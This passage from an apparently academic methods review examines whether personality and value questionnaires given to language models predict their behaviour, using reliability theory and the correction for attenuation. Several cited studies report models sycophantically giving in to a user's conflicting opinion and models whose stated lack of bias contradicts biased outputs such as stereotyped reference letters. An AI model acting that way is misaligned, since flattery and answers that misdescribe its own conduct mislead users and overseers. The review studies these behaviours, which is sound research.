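Shared errors can even make the observed correlation higher than the true one. Nimon and colleagues describe a case in which the true scores correlate at 0.50 and both measures have a reliability of 0.80, so Spearman's formula predicts an observed correlation of 0.40. If the errors correlate at 0.50, and each error also correlates at 0.10 with the other measure's true score, the observed correlation is 0.58.

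Averaging over more conversations per model makes both errors smaller. Ten conversations would raise the two reliabilities from 0.5 to 0.91 and reduce the spurious correlation from 0.40 to 0.07. Testing more models would not reduce it. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) shows for laboratory measurements that a shared error distorts the correlation however large the sample is.

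A simpler remedy is to measure the questionnaire answers and the behavior in separate conversations. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, do something similar with two scores for how difficult an image is for an image-recognition network. Both scores change somewhat each time the network is retrained. Within a single training run, the errors of the two scores correlated at 0.28, and in simulations an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated relationship by 0.15. Li and Ni therefore took the two scores from different training runs.

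Even in separate conversations, the questionnaire and the behavioral measure can share an error if both begin with the same prompt. An instruction such as "You are a caring assistant" may affect some models more than others, raising both their questionnaire scores and the warmth of their replies. This effect is an error if the researcher wants a result that holds across prompts. More runs with the same prompt would not remove it, so the researcher needs to vary the prompts independently for the two measures.

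### Correcting for attenuation

Spearman wanted to know how strongly two characteristics would correlate if he could measure them without error. Solving the formula for the true-score correlation gives the correction for attenuation:

$$r_{TU} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}}$$

In one of his examples, which Revelle and Condon retell, the correction raised the correlation between brothers' mental characteristics from 0.52 to 0.81.

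Spearman (1910) describes early critics of the correction, who argued that repeated measurements often differ because practice or fatigue has changed the person, not by chance. Practice and fatigue don't affect a fixed model that answers in fresh contexts, so this objection hardly applies here. But the correction still requires unrelated errors. In the example with unrelated true scores, it would turn the spurious correlation of 0.40 into 0.80.

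The correction can also return a correlation above 1, which is impossible. Nimon and colleagues took the average reading and writing scores of 13 American states on the SAT, a college admission test, and treated the states' long-run averages as their true scores. The reliabilities were 0.71 and 0.65, so the observed correlation should have been at most 0.68. It was 0.90, and the corrected value was 1.33. The true scores correlated at 0.91, so the observed correlation was almost exactly right, and closer than the corrected value would have been if cut down to 1.

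Shared errors, an underestimated reliability or chance can each push a corrected correlation above 1. Alpha often underestimates reliability, and dividing by too small a number makes the result too large. Chance matters most in small samples. Even if the errors in two measures are unrelated in general, their correlation in a sample of n models typically differs from zero by about 1/√(n−1), which is 0.25 for 17 models. For the same reason, the limit applies to the correlation across very many models, and a small study can exceed it by chance.

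The estimated reliabilities are uncertain, and the corrected correlation can become extremely large when one of them is close to zero. Li and Ni corrected the correlation between their two difficulty scores separately for 100 classes of images, with about 500 images in each. In 70 classes the corrected value was outside the range from −1 to 1, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that the correction's expected squared error is infinite under fairly general conditions, even when the reliabilities come from different training runs than the correlation. Extreme values become less likely as the sample grows or the reliability rises.

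Capping corrected correlations at 1 does not make them accurate. Li and Ni simulated 50 respondents, with reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4. The root-mean-square error was about 0.35 without correction and 0.72 with a correction capped at 1.

Li and Ni propose correcting the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. With 500 simulated respondents, this more than halved the average squared error compared with no correction. With 20 respondents, which is closer to the number of models in a typical study, the rule led to no correction in 94 percent of the simulations.

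*Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) criticizes the most common confidence interval for corrected correlations because it treats the reliabilities as known. For an observed correlation of 0.6 in a sample of 100 and two alphas of 0.5, that interval begins at 0.95, while the one Moss recommends begins at 0.84.

Samples of models are usually much smaller than that. Suppose the observed correlation across 17 models is 0.35, and both measures have six items and an alpha of 0.5. The corrected correlation is 0.70, but Moss's formula, which is only approximate for such a small sample, gives an interval from −0.23 to 1.

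Researchers who study people often need the correction for unreliability because they cannot test everyone many times. Models can be tested repeatedly, so it is better to reduce the error itself by averaging over runs and, where wording matters, over wordings. Once both reliabilities are around 0.95, the correction changes a correlation of 0.35 only to 0.37, so an imprecise estimate of reliability has little effect on the result.

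### Correcting only the human side

Some studies compare how strongly questionnaires correlate in people's answers and in a model's. Random error in people's answers lowers the human correlations, so the model's can look exaggerated just because its answers contain less of it. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out this explanation. For each of 272 Taiwanese students, they gave 14 versions of two open model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the student's real answers to one questionnaire and had them predict the student's answers to six others. They asked for each item separately and always took the most probable answer.

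Hsu and colleagues then measured how steeply the models' correlations rose with the students' correlations. A slope above 1 means that a model exaggerates the relationships between questionnaires. They used alpha to correct the students' correlations for attenuation. They left the models' correlations uncorrected because, in their view, a model has no equivalent of measurement error at the level of the individual student. After correction, the slopes for the models with at least 7 billion parameters were between 1.19 and 1.39.

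The decision is reasonable for sampling noise, because a second run with the same prompt, again taking the most probable answer, would give the same predictions. The ordinary correction would also be hard to justify on the model's side, because the model works from a student's actual answers, including any chance error in them. If a bad day made a student's answers gloomier than usual, the predictions may be gloomier too. The errors would then be correlated, and Spearman's formula assumes they are not.

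Reliability can still be estimated for these predictions because the data have 272 rows, one per student. A researcher could compute alpha for the predicted items or check whether the predicted scores rank the students in the same order when the prompt changes. Hsu and colleagues tried two other prompt formats with one model and 50 students. The slopes were 1.40 and 1.33, so the exaggeration did not depend on a single format, but slopes do not show whether the students stayed in the same order.

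For the larger models, correcting the predictions as well would strengthen the paper's conclusion. If the predicted scores had a reliability of 0.80 across prompts, dividing a slope of 1.19 by the square root of 0.80 would raise it to 1.33. The missing correction matters more for the smallest models, whose uncorrected slopes were only a little above 0.5. Inconsistent predictions could be one reason their correlations were so weak.

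The correction on the human side is the weaker part of the analysis. When Hsu and colleagues repeated it with 16 subscales instead of seven whole questionnaires, the alphas ranged from 0.30 to 0.92 and the slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, so the exaggeration disappeared. They attribute this mainly to two-item subscales, for which alpha often underestimates reliability, so the correction inflates the human correlations. But this can explain only part of the drop, because leaving out the four two-item subscales with the lowest alphas raised the average slope from 0.79 to 0.92, still below 1. Slopes were clearly above 1 again only when five subscales were left, which form just ten pairs.

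The analysis of whole questionnaires has its own problem, because it combines ten items about five personality traits into one score. Whether these models exaggerate human correlations once we account for error therefore depends heavily on which human scores and reliabilities we accept.

### High reliability without validity

A limit near 1 allows a strong correlation with behavior but is not evidence of one. If models give different ratings to "Tuesday is heavier than green" at a sampling temperature of zero, the limit is 1, but nobody would expect these ratings to predict how the models treat a distressed user. *From Prompts to Constructs* compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which steadily shows the highest number on its scale and gives little information about the water's temperature.

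Even a high correlation between true scores can be misleading, because true scores include any preference for one end of the scale. Suppose the researcher has the models rate from 1 to 5 how much comfort they would offer the user, instead of observing how they treat the user. A model that favors high numbers will then score high on both the Care subscale and the rating used to measure behavior.

Suppose this bias makes up 85 percent of the true-score variance in both measures, a share in the range that Meyer and colleagues found for the Big Five scales. If the traits themselves were unrelated, the true scores would correlate at 0.85. With reliabilities of 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.68, and correcting for attenuation would return it to 0.85.

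More runs and separate conversations would not reveal the problem, because the bias is neither random nor tied to one conversation. The researcher has to change one of the measures so that the bias no longer affects both in the same way. One option is to count the conversations in which the model comforts the user, since the model then has no scale on which to pick high numbers. Another is to use a Care subscale with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

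## What the limit explains in studies that compare questionnaires with behavior

A weak correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior may mean that the two have little to do with each other, or that the study measured one of them too imprecisely to tell. Spearman's formula helps separate these explanations. An observed correlation of 0.10 is evidence that the two are weakly related if the study could have found a correlation as high as 0.78, but it is much weaker evidence if the highest it could have found was 0.15.

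### Human ratings of 25 models

Contreras reports the figures needed for this check. The 25 models that had answered the 300 questions about chatbot behavior also responded to 20 everyday prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. The prompts gave the models a chance to show the behavior that the five scales describe, but did not require it. For example, one prompt was a request for restaurant recommendations, which a model can give with or without strong opinions. 151 people rated 300 of the responses on all five characteristics, or about 36 ratings per model.

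Across the models, questionnaire scores and average human ratings had a mean correlation of 0.09. Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves. The last column of the table, added here, divides the upper end of the interval by the limit. The result is roughly the highest true correlation that the data allow.

| Scale | Observed correlation | 95% interval | Reliability of human ratings | Limit | Highest plausible true correlation |
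|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 1 |

Contreras measured the questionnaire's own reliability as the correlation between the first and last 15 runs, which is at least 0.965 on every scale. Using alpha instead would hardly matter. For Verbosity, the limit would drop from 0.56 to 0.54, and the corrected correlation would rise from 0.71 to about 0.73. The human ratings largely determine the limit because they are much less reliable than the questionnaire.

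Unreliability cannot explain the low average correlation. The interval for the mean correlation has an upper end of 0.18 and the limits average about 0.65, so a true average above 0.3 is hard to reconcile with the data. Among the individual scales, Responsiveness and Boldness could still have fairly strong true correlations with behavior. Verbosity's correlation was 71 percent of its limit, but its interval includes everything from no relationship to a perfect one.

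Guardedness looks like the clearest failure, because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it slightly below average in caution, but human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations below average, and raters placed it slightly above. However, only four of the 20 prompts were about caution, and on those the correlation was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. The higher value may be chance because there are few ratings, but the scale might still predict caution in situations that call for it.

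The reliability estimates for the human ratings may also be too high. People rated only about 12 of each model's 100 responses, and two ratings of the same response could fall into different halves. If a model happened to write an unusually cautious response, both halves would reflect it, and this chance variation would count as part of the true score.

Ratings by language models offer a check on this. Contreras had three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, rate the full set of responses, except that none of them rated models from its own company. For Guardedness, human and model ratings correlated at 0.63. By the square-root limit, the human ratings should therefore have a reliability of at least 0.63², or 0.40, which would still allow a correlation of up to 0.63 with the questionnaire. For Deference, human and model ratings correlated at only 0.25, which implies a reliability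 of at least 0.06. The human ratings may therefore contain very little information about which models are deferential, so the correlation of −0.10 for that scale is inconclusive.

Contreras also used measures that need no raters. Verbosity scores correlated at 0.12 with the average number of words in a model's responses, at 0.26 with the number of disclaimers, and at 0.35 with offers to do more. Each average covers 100 responses to the same prompts, so random error should be small. But the scale's items are mostly about disclaimers, preambles and offers, so the 0.12 for length is weaker evidence against the scale than it seems. The intervals are also wide, and the one for disclaimers runs from −0.41 to 0.61.

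More reliable ratings would greatly reduce the number of models a larger study needs. If the true correlation for Verbosity were 0.40, the observed correlation with the present ratings would be about 0.22, and a study would need about 160 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Raising the reliability of the ratings from 0.31 to 0.80 would reduce that number to about 60. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that increase in reliability would require nearly nine times as many ratings per model, or about 330, and they would have to cover many more responses.

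The low average applies to this questionnaire in this wording. When the questions described situations instead of making statements, the same models ranked in an unrelated order, and Contreras did not test paraphrases. Other questions about the same behavior might therefore predict it better, but running these questions more times would not.

### Agreement with judges that are also language models

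Responsiveness scores correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Contreras suggests that the judges' ratings and the questionnaire scores may both reflect an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like that human raters do not share. If so, a researcher who relied on model judges alone would wrongly conclude that the scale is valid.

Part of the difference may come from noise in the human ratings. Suppose the judges' averages contain almost no random error, and humans and judges rate the same characteristic. The correlation with the human ratings should then be 0.53 × √0.47, or about 0.36. The observed 0.18 is lower, but 0.36 lies well within its interval. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but that test does not account for the lower reliability of the human ratings. Contreras also ran a test that does,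 which checked whether a single common characteristic could produce all three correlations. With 25 models, Contreras could not rule this out.

A shared bias is still plausible. The correlation with the judges did not fall when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these features do not explain it. For Verbosity, the judges' ratings followed word count much more closely than people's did (0.87 compared with 0.44). So judges can be highly consistent while rating something different from what people mean by "verbosity".

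### The Big Five across technical settings

Kocielnik and colleagues compared the questionnaire answers of 11 models with their behavior in four tasks. In a card game, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In a test of sycophancy, it answered moral dilemmas, read a conflicting opinion and answered again. In a test of honesty, it answered factual questions, and the researchers recorded its confidence twice. The last task measured implicit bias, or how strongly the model linked social groups with stereotyped words.

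The main analysis measured correlations within each model across the 27 technical settings, then averaged them over the models. With the questionnaire and the task in one conversation, the strongest correlations of any Big Five trait with risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty were only 0.06 or 0.07. Kocielnik and colleagues say that this "is not measurement noise", because alpha was between 0.79 and 0.86, about the same as for people. But those alphas come from the 30 personas, while the weak correlations come from the settings, where alpha was lower.

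The next table gives the limits for the four traits used in the analysis, with reliabilities in brackets, assuming behavior is measured without error. The retest values are correlations between questionnaire scores from two separate conversations.

| Trait | Limit from alpha, settings | Limit from retest, settings | Limit from retest, personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.78 (0.61) | 0.26 (0.07) | 0.41 (0.17) |
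| Conscientiousness | 0.83 (0.69) | 0.17 (0.03) | 0.24 (0.06) |
| Neuroticism | 0.85 (0.72) | 0.32 (0.10) | 0.37 (0.14) |
| Openness | 0.82 (0.67) | 0.10 (0.01) | 0.78 (0.61) |

If alpha across the settings is the right coefficient, the paper's conclusion holds after the correction, since an observed correlation of 0.06 with a limit of about 0.8 implies a true correlation of only 0.08. The conclusion does not hold if the retest correlation is the right coefficient. Even in people, personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behavior. With limits between 0.10 and 0.32, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.02 to 0.06, so we would expect values like those observed even if the models' traits predicted their behavior as well as people's do.

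Alpha counts an accidental shift in a model's answers as part of the true score, and such a shift could also influence behavior when the questionnaire and the behavioral task share a conversation. The weak correlations therefore show that variation in a model's Big Five answers hardly predicts what it does next in the same conversation. They provide very little evidence about stable traits, because changing the seed, temperature or general instruction produced almost no stable differences that behavior could reflect.

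The personas offer a better test, at least for Openness, where the limit is 0.78. In the same conversation, Openness correlated at −0.08 with honesty and at 0.09 with the implicit bias score, with signs reversed where theory predicts a negative relationship. Questionnaire error does not explain these two results well. The correlation with risk-taking was 0.21, about as high as one could expect for people, although elsewhere the paper describes all the Big Five correlations with personas as near zero. The correlations reported for separate conversations involve the other three traits and lie between −0.07 and 0.07. These results are inconclusive because the limits for those traits are low.

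A company choosing a chatbot would compare different models rather than different settings, and the results across models were less uniform. Models with higher Neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game, as theory predicts, with a standardized slope of 0.63. Models with higher Openness scores showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the prediction. With 11 models and eight such comparisons, either result could be chance, so it remains unclear whether Big Five scores help to tell models apart by their behavior.

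### Answers and behavior in the same conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts a specific act from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. The models rated two contrasting policies for each task, such as playing the card game cautiously or seeking gains.

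Within the same conversation, these answers correlated with behavior at an average of 0.40 across the three tasks the theory covers. The highest correlations were 0.22 for risk-taking, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty. The correlation was −0.59 for implicit bias, which the researchers considered outside the theory's scope.

The comparison favors the specific questions for a reason unrelated to their quality. The rows for the Big Five differ only in technical settings, while the rows for the specific questions also differ in the policy. A policy can change both the answers and the behavior a great deal, which raises reliability. Answers about intentions correlated at 0.53 between separate conversations, compared with 0.10 or less for the Big Five. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the comparison this way to test specific questions in their natural form. The gap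 between 0.40 and 0.06 therefore partly reflects the difference in how much the rows varied.

Plots of the results support this reading. For sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the points form two clusters, one for each policy. Within a single policy, higher ratings went with more of the matching behavior only in the card game. Most of the correlations therefore come from the difference between the two policies, even though each model has about 54 rows.

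Mentioning a policy also changed what the models did. They gave in to the conflicting opinion 55 percent of the time when the task had its own conversation, 43 percent after rating the policy of deferring when uncertain, and almost never after rating the policy of independent judgment. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which names no policy, lowered the rate to 17 percent and raised the average number of cards turned over from 8.9 to 13.2. A questionnaire at the start of a conversation can thus act like an instruction, and the correlation between answers and behavior then shows that the model follows that instruction.

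The correlation between questionnaire answers about sycophancy and sycophantic behavior fell from 0.47 to −0.07 when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. Noise in the questionnaire cannot fully explain this drop, because the answers correlated at 0.59 between conversations, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.77 with error-free behavior. The behavior correlated at −0.02 between the two kinds of conversation. This figure is not a retest reliability, since the conversations differed in what came before the task. But together with the changes in how often models gave in, it strongly suggests that the original correlation came from the shared context.

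The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, and the one for implicit bias changed from −0.59 to −0.66. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret these as signs of something stable in the models. This interpretation calls for caution because they scored behavior by how well it fits the policy in the questionnaire. A model that shows the same strong bias whatever it has read gets a low score for the policy of unbiased categorization and a high score for the policy of fast, intuitive answers. If it also gives the first policy higher ratings, the correlation is strongly negative, although its behavior never changed.

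That is still a real mismatch between a model's answers and its behavior, but it does not show that models with stronger intentions to avoid bias are more biased than others. Averaging opposite policies largely cancels out the fit scores, so this analysis can hardly detect differences between models. The paper's estimates of the relationship across models in separate conversations are indeed all between −0.09 and 0.00.

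The result for honesty also rests on a few models. In separate conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. The published interval for the average is roughly 0.4 to 0.6, but it treats all the rows of a model as independent observations. The rows form only two clusters per model, so the 11 models provide much less information than nearly 600 independent rows would. Some models' answers do match their behavior in another conversation, but it is unclear how common this is.

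### Reference letters, housing and moral advice

Jung and colleagues compared the test scores of 16 models with their responses to tasks closer to everyday use, after excluding another model that did not follow the task instructions. To measure sexism, they asked the models for reference letters for 24 men and 24 women and counted stereotyped words, such as "warm" for women and "leader" for men. To measure racism, they asked which neighborhoods white and Black people should move to and compared how prosperous the recommended areas were. To measure moral values, they asked for advice on 227 dilemmas and had GPT-4o judge whether the advice supported the relevant moral foundation.

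The rank correlations between test scores and behavior were all negative or weakly positive. Those for sexism and racism were negative, and the paper describes them as weak to strong. Jung and colleagues follow a convention in which a strong correlation has an absolute value of at least 0.70.

The paper does not provide the numbers needed for a limit. Its reliability results are shares of unchanged answers, which cannot stand in for a reliability coefficient, and the behavioral measures have no reliability estimates at all. This matters especially for racism, where the score is a difference between two averages. If two averages have equal variances, a reliability of ρ and a correlation of r with each other, the reliability of their difference is

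$$\rho_{\text{difference}} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

Suppose the averages for white and Black users each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8 across models, because models that recommend prosperous areas to one group tend to do so for the other. The difference between the two averages then has a reliability of only 0.5, so even a perfect test of racism could not be expected to correlate with it above 0.71. Jung and colleagues could check the reliability of the difference in their data with their five runs per model.

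The weak correlations therefore leave the question open, particularly with 16 models. But the strong negative ones rule out the positive relationship that a valid test should show, whatever the reliabilities are, because random error does not systematically reverse the sign of a correlation. For a correlation of −0.70 across 16 models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.89 to −0.31.

Model size may be part of the explanation. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but recommended neighborhoods more unequally. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive topics may trigger responses learned in safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but often used words like "warm" in its letters for women.

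The moral dilemmas have another problem, which better reliability would not solve. In one of the 37 dilemmas for Care, a previously gentle dog has seriously injured a neighbor's child, and the owner must decide whether to have it put down. The scoring counts putting the dog down as the caring choice because it protects other people. A model with a high score on the Care subscale, which also has items about compassion, could reasonably advise the owner to keep the dog safely away from children. A low correlation could therefore mean that the questionnaire fails to predict caring behavior, or that the model's choices fit a different definition of caring from the researchers'.

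### Questionnaires as a measure of behavior

Serapio-García and colleagues found much higher criterion correlations for their best models. But most of their criteria were other questionnaires, which the models answered under the same 1,250 prompts. For example, they compared Agreeableness scores with scores on a questionnaire about aggression. A prompt that makes the model answer as a friendly person should raise the first score and lower the second, even though the model hasn't done anything friendly or aggressive.

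Shared wording in the prompts could cause shared errors that raise these correlations further. The correlations reflect how consistently a model plays a character when it answers a questionnaire, and the same character may behave differently in a card game or when a user disagrees with it.

In the persona experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, answers about intentions became more stable with personas, and their correlation between separate conversations rose from 0.53 to 0.67. If behavior were measured with perfect reliability, answers this stable could correlate with it at up to 0.82. In separate conversations, however, the correlations with behavior were only 0.09 for sycophancy and 0.10 for risk-taking. For honesty, where the researchers measured attitudes instead of intentions, the correlation was 0.38, lower than the 0.53 without personas. Unstable questionnaire answers are therefore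 unlikely to explain the weak results, but unstable behavior could, since nobody has yet repeated these tasks under identical conditions to measure their reliability.
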